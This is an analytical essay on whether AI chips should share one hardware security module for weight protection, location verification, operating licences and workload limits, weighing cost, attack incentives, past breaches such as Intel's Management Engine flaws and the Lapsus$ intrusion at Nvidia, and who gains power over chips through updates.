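- Two jobs share an enclosure if the same physical barrier protects the hardware for both. The parts inside can still have different makers, keys and firmware. Petrie and Aarne keep the enclosure separate from the guarantee processor partly so that different parties can make them.
- They share a die, a single piece of silicon, if their circuits are on the same chip. The circuits don't have to trust each other. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the design's requirements, gives the example of Intel's Management Engine, a small security processor with its own isolated domain on a larger chip.
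- They share a device key if one secret key signs statements for both. A location check can use the key that signs a GPU's attestation reports, even if the rest of the location software runs on the CPU.
- They share firmware if one program does both jobs. Two separate security chips can also run copies of the same program with different keys.
- They share an update authority if the same organisation signs changes for both. A manufacturer could sign the firmware for its GPUs and its network cards, although these are separate devices. Conversely, one GPU could contain a processor that only the manufacturer can update and another whose rules several states have to approve.

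Most of the savings come from sharing the enclosure and the die, which are expensive to design and manufacture. A second key costs almost nothing, since it is only a short secret number. A second program takes some work to write, and a second update authority adds administration. But the key, the firmware and the update authority largely determine whether one failure spreads to several jobs, and who can change what the chip does. It may therefore be possible to avoid most of the concern and keep most of the savings by sharing the enclosure and die but giving each job its own key, firmware and update authority.

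### Where the module could sit

Petrie and Aarne compare several parts of existing servers that could take on the shared functions. One is the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), a standard plug-in board for managing a server. An operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard.

| Place | What it can observe | Who could add it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor on the AI chip | Potentially everything in the chip, including its memory | The manufacturer | Outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
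| Network card | Traffic between servers, possibly the chip's memory | A third party, with the operator's help | Misses traffic that doesn't leave the rack |
| DC-SCM | Power use and other data about the board, possibly the chip's memory | A third party or the operator | Easier to feed false readings, because it is off the main data path |

Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. One group, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the GPU, including the circuits that control its memory. The manufacturer could reprogram such a processor through a firmware update. It would also be hard to tamper with, because its signals stay inside the chip. In a new design, putting a guarantee processor on the main die would prevent a supply-chain attack in which someone diverts chips before the factory adds one.

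The network card handles all the data that a server exchanges with the wider network. Amazon uses its own cards in its NVL72 systems, so replacing the standard cards is evidently possible. But a rack has 72 cards, one for each GPU, and the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink, which bypasses the cards. A card could try to read the GPU's memory directly, although a sophisticated attacker might fake the readings. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

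The DC-SCM would be the easiest to fit because the chips' speed hardly depends on it. The NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version of the standard board with the same electrical connections.

Only a processor on the AI chip seems suited to all four jobs. The GPU has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them, and a network card can't protect them once they are inside the GPU. A network card that enforced a licence could cut the GPU off from other servers but couldn't stop it from working with the other GPUs in its rack. A removable board with its own device key would prove only the board's location. A third party might still build a useful verification device, but a single module for all four jobs would need the cooperation of Nvidia and its competitors.

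### Do the jobs need the same parts?

The argument for sharing has three premises: the jobs need the same parts, those parts are slow and costly to build, and commercial buyers who want weight protection will pay for them. If all three are true, governments could get most of the hardware for location checks, licences and workload limits at little extra cost.

| Part | Weight protection | Location verification | Operating licence | Workload limit |
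|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and attestation | Yes | Yes | Useful | Yes, to combine counts from several chips |
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a firmware licence | Yes |
| Encryption of data leaving the chip | Yes | No | No | Yes, for rules about groups of chips |
| Protected clock or cycle counter | No | No, the landmark server keeps time | Yes | For some rules |
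| Measurement of the chip's work | No | No | No | Yes |
| Means of stopping the chip | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical protection | Must wipe keys in time | Must keep the key in the chip | Must disable the chip in time | Must disable the chip in time |

The overlap is greatest in the first two rows, but AI chips already have these parts. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based location checks rely on this existing attestation. These checks need hardly anything from a new module. Scher and Thiergart likewise call location verification a narrow application of flexHEG, not its main purpose.

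Much of the new work is in the next four rows, and of these, weight protection needs only the encryption. It doesn't need a counter that tracks a licence or a circuit that stops the chip. A manufacturer that built a module only for weight protection would probably leave these out, and a later firmware update couldn't add the missing circuits.

Physical protection is the most important new part that several jobs could share, but the jobs need different levels of it. Baker and colleagues' verification methods require secure boot that nobody can secretly disable, but they treat confidential computing and tamper-proofing as helpful extras. They also note that tamper protection can be built into the chip or placed around the server.

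Even jobs that share a tamper-responsive enclosure may need it to respond differently. Wiping the keys is enough to protect the weights, but enforcing a licence also requires disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would destroy the chip with a voltage surge. Engineers could add these to existing designs. Another option is to spread thousands of antifuses (tiny elements that a high voltage permanently connects) through the chip, but the manufacturer would have to design these in from the start.

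The first premise is therefore only partly true. Location checks share an existing key. Weight protection, licences and workload limits could share an enclosure, but no such enclosure exists.

### How much time and money sharing saves

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware allows one to four years to add the changes to all leading AI chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old generation in frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, flexHEG chips would displace the others between September 2030 and November 2034. The displacement estimate assumes that the total computing power in use keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, older chips would matter for longer.

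Sharing a module saves time mainly when its functions are needed one after another. Suppose manufacturers built an enclosure only for weight protection, and Congress required licences in January 2031. Adding a separate licensing module would mean another wait for new chips, which would replace the existing ones between 2034 and 2038. If the first module could already count cycles and stop the chip, a firmware update might be enough. Sharing would save little time if companies developed both modules at once.

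Sharing could even delay weight protection. Scher and Thiergart expect new, more secure chips to take at least two years longer, including time for extensive testing and for states to become confident that nobody has planted a backdoor. A company that only wants to protect its own weights wouldn't need to wait for a rival state to trust the chip.

The cost of designing the shared parts twice looks small. Petrie and Aarne's work plan allows 2–10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 12–44 for the guarantee processor, so a second set would take 14–54 person-years, or $7–27 million at $500,000 per person-year. This excludes the 38 or more person-years the plan allows for describing workloads and checking them automatically, which only rules about workloads need. It also excludes manufacturing and certification, but it roughly fits Petrie and Aarne's budget of $10–100 million for the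 whole programme. The Institute for Progress suggests spending around $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype.

Hardware in every chip costs much more. Petrie and Aarne's rough guesses about what developers would tolerate are easier to judge with an example. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 AI chips costs $4 billion in total, or $40,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the building and equipment.

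| Situation | Tolerable added cost | For the data centre | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1–2% | $40–80 million | $400–800 |
| Regulation requires it | 5% | $200 million | $2,000 |
| Senior leaders are committed | 20% | $800 million | $8,000 |

Suppose an enclosure and guarantee processor add $700 per chip. That comes to $70 million, or 1.75%, for one data centre, which developers might accept without a legal requirement. A second set for licences would bring the total to $140 million, or 3.5%, which they would accept only if regulation required it. Sharing one set could therefore lead developers to adopt it without new laws. The $70 million saved at one data centre is also more than double the highest estimate for designing the shared parts again.

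The enclosure's size affects the cost too. An enclosure around a whole rack should be faster to design than one around each chip, because it doesn't have to fit so closely. But opening it for repairs would weaken its security. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days when training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and that confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If the interruptions were spread evenly across the chips, a group of 72 would have about two in that time. Not all of these would require opening the enclosure, but a sealed rack would probably need spare chips.

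Slower computing may cost more than the hardware. The 10–13% loss of training speed that Asad and Grunseid give is equivalent to $400–520 million of capacity in the hypothetical data centre. Sharing a module can't remove that loss, but using separate modules could add to it. If the GPU encrypts its traffic to protect the weights, a separate monitoring device would need the keys and would have to decrypt the data, inspect it and encrypt it again. A shared module could inspect the data first and encrypt it only once. For workload limits, avoiding this extra work may be a better reason to share than saving on parts.

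### Will customers pay for it?

Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and demand for better model security to drive the development of flexHEG's main components. In their scenario, confidential computing and custom network cards gradually grow into a general verification system. Companies would use it for their own purposes first, which would reveal flaws before governments relied on it.

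Companies that wanted to protect data and models created the market for confidential computing, and others have since used it for oversight. Two oversight projects did not have to wait for a new kind of chip. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used existing confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run AI safety evaluations confidentially. Commerce Department audits will now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which began as a tool for running data centres.

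It is less clear that customers will pay for physical protection. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority in their work plan because they think companies will probably develop it anyway to protect model weights. Yet customers have evidently bought confidential computing without a secure enclosure. TamperSec's work on enclosures suggests that somebody expects demand, but the enclosure, which is the largest new part the jobs could share, has the weakest commercial record.

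The Institute for Progress supports the same technology but is more pessimistic about the market. It thinks companies are unlikely to develop the verification hardware on their own, or fast enough for the data centres now being built, because no company has all the necessary skills, resources and incentives. Demand for weight protection could still be strong. A developer may pay for encryption that keeps its weights secret, but it gains much less from a counter that limits its training runs or a published design that rival states can inspect.

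The protection may also benefit someone other than the chip's buyer, as when a cloud company buys the GPUs but another company owns the model. The cloud company can charge for confidential computing, but few customers would pay extra for a chip that needs a licence. Customers who run only open-weight models have no weights to protect.

Adding the other jobs could reduce sales. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry association ITI argues that even hinting at workload verification would worsen foreign buyers' worries about privacy and security. ITI has an interest in opposing the bill, and Huizenga removed workload verification from the list of required studies in 2025. The concern still seems reasonable, because a buyer can't easily tell whether somebody plans to switch on a dormant control.

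Government demand could fill some of the gap. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring the hardware for exports to some countries, for government purchases, and in security standards such as FedRAMP, which covers cloud services used by US agencies. They note that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would also have the Commerce Department develop incentives for industry-wide adoption of chip security mechanisms, which would be unnecessary if customers were certain to pay for everything.

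Commercial buyers will probably keep paying for device keys, attestation and encryption. They might also pay for an enclosure if developers become more worried about physical theft. Somebody else would have to pay for the parts used only for licences and workload limits.

### Where the requirements conflict

Even if the money is available, a shared module has to serve people with different interests. A developer running its model in its own data centre is also the operator, and weight protection defends it against thieves. If the model runs on somebody else's machines, weight protection has to defend the model's owner against the operator. A licence constrains the operator in both cases.

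Dalrymple tries to reconcile these aims by dividing control. The chip's owner should be able to trust that the module won't reveal or alter its data, while the authority should be able to decide which computations can run. These goals are compatible in principle, since a chip can refuse to run a computation without revealing anything. In practice, security also depends on the operator's cooperation. A developer protecting its own weights wants to install security updates quickly and will pay for guards. But if an update also tightens a licence, the developer has a reason to delay it, which leaves the weights vulnerable for longer. Separate firmware for security and licensing would avoid this.

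Disconnecting a data centre from the internet makes it harder to steal weights but prevents a landmark server from timing the chips' replies. Dalrymple suggests using satellites that constantly broadcast signed signals. The data centre could receive these with an antenna and pass them to the chips through a data diode, so no data would have to leave the building.

Satellite positioning would be harder to make reliable than the exchange with a landmark server. A receiver normally works out its position from differences in the arrival times of several satellites' signals. A smuggler could put the antenna in Singapore and forward its signals to a chip in Shenzhen. All the signals would arrive late by the same amount, so the differences would still indicate Singapore. To detect the delay, the chip would need its own accurate clock. The signals would take about 9 milliseconds to travel the 2,600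 km even at the speed of light, but a clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by that much in two and a half hours.

The diode also prevents the chip from reporting the result. The chip could use the signals to enforce its own location restriction, but an outside authority would learn where the chip is only if someone carried a signed statement out of the building. The on-site audits that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends for such sites seem simpler.

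Security fixes and rule changes need different update procedures. When a flaw exposes weights, the manufacturer should be able to fix it within days. Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties approve each rule change so that nobody can impose restrictions alone, but requiring the same approval for security fixes could delay them. If five parties take 1, 3, 7, 20 and 60 days to review an update, a fix that needs one signature is ready after 1 day, one that needs three after 7 days, and one that needs four after 20 days. The reviewers would also learn about the flaw before chip owners could fix it, and some might want to exploit it.

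Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures when an update only changes a setting within an agreed range, and more when it replaces the whole system. This works well for adjusting a limit on training but badly for security fixes, which usually change the program itself and would need the most signatures. Dalrymple wants rule changes to be possible as often as every ten minutes in an emergency, which would leave even less time for review. One solution is to let the manufacturer update the weight-protection firmware without other parties' signatures, while several parties control the rules. The hardware would then have to prevent that firmware from changing the code that enforces the rules.

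Tamper responses raise a similar difficulty. To protect weights, the module should wipe its keys at the first sign of an intrusion, but sensors sometimes give false alarms. If one chip in 1,000 has a false alarm each year, the invented data centre has 100 a year, or one every three to four days. If the module wipes only the temporary keys that decrypt the weights, the operator can restart the machine and attest again. This would be a minor nuisance, since Meta's training run continued despite almost nine interruptions a day on far fewer chips.

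Wiping the device key is more serious. The chip could no longer prove its identity, so it would fail its location checks as a smuggled chip would. If it had to sign its licence requests, it would also stop working when its current licence ran out. Permanently disabling chips would cost about $4 million a year in the example, at $40,000 each. The module could wipe the temporary keys on weak evidence, and wipe the device key or disable the chip only on strong evidence. But waiting for stronger evidence would give a skilled attacker more time to reach the device key, putting every job that relies on that key at risk.

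## What an attacker gains from breaking a shared module

The danger to every job that relies on the device key is part of a broader objection to sharing, which has three premises:

1. Every extra job adds code and connections to the module, so there are more places where it can have a flaw.
2. Jobs that share a key, firmware or an update authority can all fail in a single break.
3. The combined reward attracts attackers who wouldn't find any one job worth attacking.

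Most of this risk is still in the future because methods of enforcing limits on chips remain largely policy proposals, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes. Someone who breaks the security module of a current Nvidia GPU might steal weights or fake attestations, but the GPU has no operating licence to bypass.

### More code, more flaws

To protect weights, the module has to check firmware, sign statements and exchange encryption keys. Licensing adds a program that reads licence files supplied by the chip's owner, who may be the attacker. Location checks add a program that answers messages from the network. Workload limits probably add the most code, because the module has to interpret what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne treat mistakes in this interpretation, such as a rule that misclassifies a workload, as a weakness separate from ordinary firmware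 bugs.

Suppose that for each of the four jobs there is a 5% chance per year that somebody finds a serious flaw in its code. If each job has its own module, only a flaw in the weight-protection code exposes the weights, so the yearly chance of exposure is 5%. If all four jobs run in one program and any flaw gives control of the whole module, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance that at least one job fails is about 19% in both designs, but in the shared program the other three fail with it.

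The example makes sharing look worse than it is because it assumes that separate modules have no code in common. Each module would need secure boot and a way to sign statements. Four teams writing these parts separately would probably make more mistakes than one team that wrote them once and tested them thoroughly. If all four teams copied the same code, one flaw in it would still break all four modules.

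### Eight flaws in Intel's Management Engine

Intel has already had this problem with its Management Engine, the small security processor on many of its chips. Petrie and Aarne list theft protection and licensing among its features, and it also lets companies manage their computers remotely. In 2017, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies reported flaws in the engine to Intel, according to eWeek's *Intel Issues Critical Firmware Update for Management Engine Flaws*. Intel then reviewed the firmware in depth and published an advisory, *Security Review Cumulative Update* (2017), which lists eight vulnerabilities in the engine and two related products. These vulnerabilities affected eight generations of Core processors and several server lines.

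One successful attack could defeat several protections. An attacker could impersonate the engine, making the computer's attestation unreliable, and run programs hidden from both the user and the operating system. The attacker could also access secrets that other companies relied on the engine to protect.

The remote-management feature gave attackers another way in. It contained two of the eight flaws, including the only one that an attacker might exploit over a network, although even that required administrator access. Intel said consumer computers with older firmware versions were unaffected, apparently because they lacked the management features for businesses.

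Separate products also had flaws in common. Intel lists two faults in the core of the firmware three times each, for the Management Engine, its server counterpart, and a version used in smaller processors such as the Atom. The descriptions and severity scores are identical, so the three products probably shared the faulty code.

To restore an affected machine fully, its owner had to update both the firmware and Intel's licensing software. Intel planned no fix for the two oldest versions, which it no longer supported. The advisory doesn't report that anyone had used the flaws. Most of them required local or physical access to the computer, which protects an ordinary user reasonably well but is a much weaker safeguard for weight protection or licensing, where the attacker may be the operator of the machine.

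### One chip or ten thousand

The damage from a break also depends on how many chips it affects. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need only one device to steal sensitive data, but might have to modify thousands or millions of devices to escape licensing.

Suppose the physical work of breaking the module costs $20,000 per chip. A thief who wants a model's weights has to break only one chip that can decrypt them, so the work costs $20,000. A company that wants to run 10,000 chips without licences has to break all of them, which costs $200 million. If half of all attempts destroy a $30,000 chip, the thief should expect to spend about $70,000 and the company about $700 million.

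The company also needs time. If a team takes two days per chip, 20 teams would need 1,000 days to tamper with 10,000 chips, even if no attempt failed. A project involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that fears whistleblowers to involve only a few trusted employees and to tamper with no more chips than it could plausibly report lost.

The thief's task is easier in every way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that designers of confidential computing have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead, and recent physical attacks reflect that choice.

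The other two jobs fall on different sides of this divide:

| Attacker's aim | Job to defeat | Chips to break physically |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a model | Weight protection | One that can obtain the decryption key |
| Hide 10,000 smuggled chips | Location verification | 10,000, because each has its own device key |
| Run 10,000 chips without licences | Operating licence | 10,000 |
| Train a model above a cap on operations | Workload limit | Possibly one |

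The last row follows from how the proposed scheme counts operations. Each module passes on a log of the operations behind a result, and the next module trusts it. A single compromised module could receive a half-trained model whose log shows 9 × 10^25 operations and send the model on with an empty log. The other chips could then continue training with almost the whole allowance of 10^26 operations. The modules would not detect this, though an inspector might notice that a very capable model had supposedly needed hardly any computation.

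Petrie and Aarne describe a similar weakness in the encryption between flexHEG devices. To save effort, each device would use one key for everything it sends to a group. A compromised member of the group could therefore read the sender's messages or fake new ones. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their messages with their own device key. This would help expose fakes but wouldn't stop the compromised member from reading messages.

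### Breaks that work on every chip

The gap between one chip and 10,000 depends on the attacker having to repeat the work. A rough formula for the cost of an attack is:

total cost = development cost + cost per chip × number of chips

Suppose developing any of the following attacks costs $30 million. The figures are again invented:

| Method | Cost per chip | Total for one chip | Total for 10,000 chips |
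|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | $20,000 | $30.02 million | $230 million |
| Reusable firmware flaw | $10 | About $30 million | $30.1 million |
| Stolen signing key | Almost nothing | About $30 million | About $30 million |

An attacker who finds a firmware flaw in one chip can reuse it on others because they all run the same program. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty, assigns thousands of experts to look for flaws, and then exploits whatever they find across all its chips.

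The damage from a stolen signing key depends on what the key signs. Petrie warns that a thief with the key for operating licences could issue unlimited licences, but the key wouldn't reveal any weights. The firmware signing key is more dangerous, because chips would accept a thief's firmware as genuine even if it leaked weights, signed false statements and ignored licences. A manufacturer that spent heavily on the enclosure could still lose all of the module's protections at once if this key were stolen in a break-in at its offices.

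Other secrets can have the same effect. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, opening the enclosure destroys a key the chip needs to decrypt its firmware. But an attacker with an unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it to unlock every opened chip, and Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

Ansari also separates attacks that scale to many chips from those that don't. He expects commercial companies to look mainly for flaws in firmware and licence checks, and better-funded groups to attack selected chips physically. States with specialised laboratories could edit the circuits of individual chips, but he considers doing this to thousands economically implausible. He is more worried that a state could insert a backdoor into every chip of a production run during design or manufacture.

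Nvidia makes a related argument against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which describes kill switches as single points of failure and a gift to hackers. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia has an interest in avoiding mandatory controls, and its GPUs already depend on firmware signing keys that a thief could misuse. Still, licences would add a new danger, because an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence-signing key would eventually stop all the chips that need renewals, without touching any of them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy to guard.

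### Adding up the rewards

Suppose a reusable flaw costs $30 million to find and exploit. The weights it exposes are worth $20 million to the attacker, and running 10,000 chips without licences is worth $15 million. If each job has its own module, neither is worth attacking, because the attacker would lose $10 million on the weights module and $15 million on the licence module. If both jobs share a module, the attacker gets $35 million in value for the same $30 million, a gain of $5 million.

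An attacker benefits fully only if they can use or sell both the weights and the chips. A smuggler with 10,000 chips may not know a buyer for stolen weights, but a state could well want both.

The rewards also add up only if the attacker can reuse the break on other chips. Opening one enclosure yields weights worth $20 million and the licence-free use of one chip, worth $1,500. To collect the rest of the $15 million in licence-free use, the attacker would have to spend almost $200 million opening the other chips. Sharing an enclosure therefore adds very little to the reward for a physical attack, but sharing firmware or a signing key can add a lot.

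A module that can stop the chip also creates an opportunity for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state might plant a backdoor that disables a rival's chips on a signal, or one that introduces subtle errors into their work. They compare the second to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Neither backdoor would give the attacker weights or free computing, so counting only what an attacker could steal understates the reward.

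Supporters of sharing can reply that a designer with one module can spend the security budgets of two on it. Ansari describes a single enclosed guarantee processor as a single point of failure, but also says it lets the designer concentrate the defensive budget in "one hardened perimeter". If pooling raised the cost of a break from $30 million to $60 million, the $35 million reward would no longer justify the attack. An increase of just over one-sixth would be enough.

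This reply works only if the money saved by sharing is spent on defence. A manufacturer can't also use it to make the module cheaper, which was the main financial reason for sharing. The money must also make the easiest attack more expensive. Spending another $30 million on the enclosure achieves little if an attacker can still find a bug in the licensing program, or bribe an employee, for $30 million.

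The reward must also stay below the new $60 million cost of an attack. A flaw that works on every chip exposes every model that runs on those chips. With two models worth $20 million each, the total reward is $55 million, so the defence still holds. With three, the reward is $75 million and the attack is profitable again. Pooled defence therefore seems most convincing for a chip that handles one developer's models, and least convincing for a standard module in most of the world's AI chips.

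Some evidence suggests that sustained effort makes secure boot harder to break. Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone, on which people commonly bypassed secure boot until the mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated for several years. But the owner of a licensed chip, unlike most iPhone owners, may not want updates.

### What intruders demanded from Nvidia in 2022

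Attackers have already tried to remove a usage limit from Nvidia's products. Nvidia learned of an intrusion into its systems on 23 February 2022, according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of data. Sophos reports that the group demanded that Nvidia release an update removing the Lite Hash Rate limiter from all its 30-series graphics cards, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if the company refused.

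The limiter was a simple workload limit that made the cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* explains that it was meant to deter miners who were hoarding cards during a shortage. Earlier workarounds had either restored only part of the mining speed or installed malicious software. According to Forkast, Lapsus$ also tried to sell what it claimed was a driver that removed the limit, so it evidently expected people to pay for one.

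The group's demand is an example of an attack on a whole fleet. Lapsus$ put pressure on Nvidia, the update authority, which could unlock millions of cards with an update, so the group didn't have to modify the cards itself.

According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the stolen files also included two old certificates for signing software. Windows used such certificates to recognise software from Nvidia. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reports that security researchers soon found malicious files signed with at least two of the company's certificates. The signatures made these files appear genuine and helped them get past some of Windows' defences, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*.

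TechTarget calls the certificates valid, but Cymulate's *Leaked stolen Nvidia cert can sign Windows malware* (2022) says one expired in 2014. The disagreement matters little because attackers could still use the expired certificate to sign malicious software for Windows.

The breach is only partial evidence for the combined-reward argument. The leaked certificates were for Windows software and are separate from the keys that GPUs use to check their firmware. Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information, but not how much data was taken. It's also unclear whether the intruders attacked because of the limiter or only thought of it after they got in. But they tried to profit from several kinds of stolen material at once, which is what the argument predicts for a shared module.

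### Separate keys and isolated firmware

The easiest remedy is to give each job its own key. If location checks and weight protection use different keys, a thief who copies the location key can fake the chip's position but can't use that key to request weights. This doesn't help if the same firmware can use both keys, because a flaw in the firmware would give access to both.

Signing keys can also vary between chips, and Petrie suggests using a different licence key for each batch. If 100,000 chips are in 20 equal batches, one stolen key frees 5,000 of them. This helps only if the keys are stored in different places, since a thief who gets into a single vault may take all 20.

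He also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Suppose any three of five keys are enough to sign, and each key has a 10% chance of being stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key. This also protects against accidental loss, because three surviving keys can still sign. It works less well if all five parties store their keys in the same product, since one flaw could expose them all.

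Isolated firmware limits the damage from bugs. In the earlier example with four jobs, suppose the hardware keeps the programs apart, and there is a 1% chance per year that somebody finds a serious flaw in the parts they still share. The chance of exposing the weights is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%, compared with about 19% for the single program. This is nearly as good as a separate module, but only if the shared parts are much safer than the programs above them. Licensing by firmware update, as Petrie proposes, would rely on the same secure boot and rollback protection as the weights do, so a flaw in either mechanism could defeat both licensing and weight protection.

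Today's AI chips don't seem well prepared for attacks on a shared module. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended a region of the chip used only for security, because a simpler design is easier to protect. Nvidia's GPUs instead use the GPU System Processor, which also handles other tasks.

### A separate guarantee processor

The flexHEG design puts the rules in a separate guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne expect this processor to be easier to audit than a whole AI chip, since it can be smaller and simpler, and its makers could publish its design without revealing trade secrets.

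A separate processor suits operating licences well. It can count cycles and check signatures without access to a model's weights, so a flaw in it wouldn't reveal them. Petrie's distributed security blocks offer a similar separation. An attacker who bypassed them could use the chip, but one who stole the device key would still need a licence to run the chip.

Workload limits are harder to separate because a guarantee processor that inspects a model's data before encryption can also leak that data, even from a different piece of silicon. A processor that receives only an operation count would be much safer, but it could enforce fewer kinds of rule and would depend on the counting circuit being trustworthy.

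Dedicated security hardware can also be broken. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification. They still consider separate devices more promising than on-chip features for checking international agreements, partly because designers wouldn't have to trade security against the AI chip's speed.

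### Revocation and repair

After the manufacturer revokes a copied device key, developers can refuse to release weights to any machine that uses it, and operators of landmark servers can stop accepting answers signed with it. But refusing further licences does not limit the use of a chip that no longer checks them.

Firmware fixes have the same limitation. A developer can require the new version before releasing its next model, but an owner who is using the flaw to avoid licences has no reason to install it. The licensing check that would normally force the update no longer works.

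Stolen signing keys may be impossible to replace. Petrie proposes building the public key for licences into the circuits of each security block, so that nobody can change it. If a thief steals the matching private key, the public key on chips already in use therefore can't be replaced. He also suggests including several kinds of block with different cryptography. That would help if the kinds used different signing keys, because the thief would have to steal more than one.

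Even an expiry date works only if the device checking it enforces it, as Nvidia's leaked certificate showed. A chip in an isolated data centre without a reliable clock or a current list of revoked keys could accept an old signature for years.

### Outside testing

All these remedies depend on the quality of the parts that remain shared. Outside researchers who examined Intel's Management Engine prompted a review that found flaws across eight generations of processors. Yet hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel said its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it reported for 2024, which may be because its teams are very thorough or because too few outsiders were looking.

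Outsiders also have little financial incentive to report flaws. When Baker and colleagues wrote their report in 2025, Nvidia had no programme that paid them to do so. Companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. In the example of the shared module, the same flaw could bring an attacker $35 million. Publishing the design might attract more testers. One interviewee described a laboratory that did 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware, which is easier to study.

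Testing is most valuable before manufacture, because an update cannot fix a flaw in the chip's read-only memory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A manufacturer could offer $10 million for finding such a flaw before manufacture, which is less than 0.01% of that replacement cost.

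## Who gains power over the chips

Even if nobody ever breaks the module, somebody has the right to change its firmware and rules. The people who designed it to protect weights may have no wish to control anyone's computing, but whoever holds the update keys ten years later may think differently. The worry about policy leverage, the power over chip owners that comes from controlling licences, rules or updates, rests on three claims:

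1. Whoever sets rules that a chip enforces can control other people's computing very cheaply.
2. If an update can change the module, the rules can grow without new hardware.
3. Buyers can't easily confirm that this won't happen.

If all three are true, a buyer has reason to be wary even of a module that currently only protects weights.

### How cheap the control would be

Petrie and colleagues, who support the technology, accept that rule-setters could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips. If the equipment in the hypothetical $4 billion data centre with 100,000 chips lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $2.7 million. An authority that withheld licences for 30 days would cost the owner about $82 million and spend almost nothing itself. A foreign government would need help from local courts or police to close the same data centre by ordinary means.

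A general rule gives less power than a licence because it applies to everyone and can't easily single out one owner. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority of states could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country.

### Whether verification alone gives anyone power

Petrie and colleagues say that a module that only verifies gives states no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. But they also say that verification works only if owners expect some punishment for refusing or breaking the rules, such as an end to further chip sales.

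Suppose a location report shows that 2,000 of the data centre's chips are missing, and the US government stops the owner from buying spare parts or new chips. If 5% of the remaining 98,000 chips fail each year, about 93,000 still work after one year and 84,000 after three. The owner also can't carry out any planned expansion. These effects are serious, but much slower than those of refusing to renew a 30-day licence, which could leave the owner with no working chips in about a month.

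The US government could already refuse these sales without a location report, but the report makes it easier to target a single company. Threatening one company does less damage to US trade and diplomacy than restricting a whole country, so the government may make such threats more often. The claim that verification adds no coercive power therefore seems right about the chip but too strong about the whole system. For honest companies in the same country, though, targeted punishment is better than country-wide restrictions.

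### How the rules could grow

An update to a module built only for weight protection can't add functions that need circuits the module lacks. Firmware could still stop today's GPUs from working without a licence, but an owner with the right equipment might get around that restriction.

Owners can also, in principle, refuse an update they dislike, but using one module for several purposes weakens this protection. Suppose a cloud company runs other companies' models. The chip manufacturer issues new firmware to fix a flaw that could leak weights, and the developers then release their models only to machines that have it. If the firmware also adds a licence check, the cloud company has to accept the check or lose its customers, even if no government requires the update. If weight protection had separate firmware, the company could install the security fix alone.

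Requirements can grow even if the technology stays the same. Less than a year after presenting Fleet Intelligence as voluntary, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud providers must use it. Nvidia hasn't said that the tool can stop a chip, but a buyer who accepted it in 2025 as a voluntary way to monitor chips could now reasonably ask what else might be required later.

### What a buyer can check

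Attestation shows which firmware a chip is running today, but not which firmware the update authority will sign next year. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can also change who approves later updates. A buyer therefore has to trust whoever controls updates in the future, as well as whoever controls them now.

Secret updates are a further problem, because it is hard to prove that somebody didn't sign an update. Petrie and Aarne explain that this would probably require evidence from every device that holds their private key, whereas a signature is itself proof that somebody did sign.

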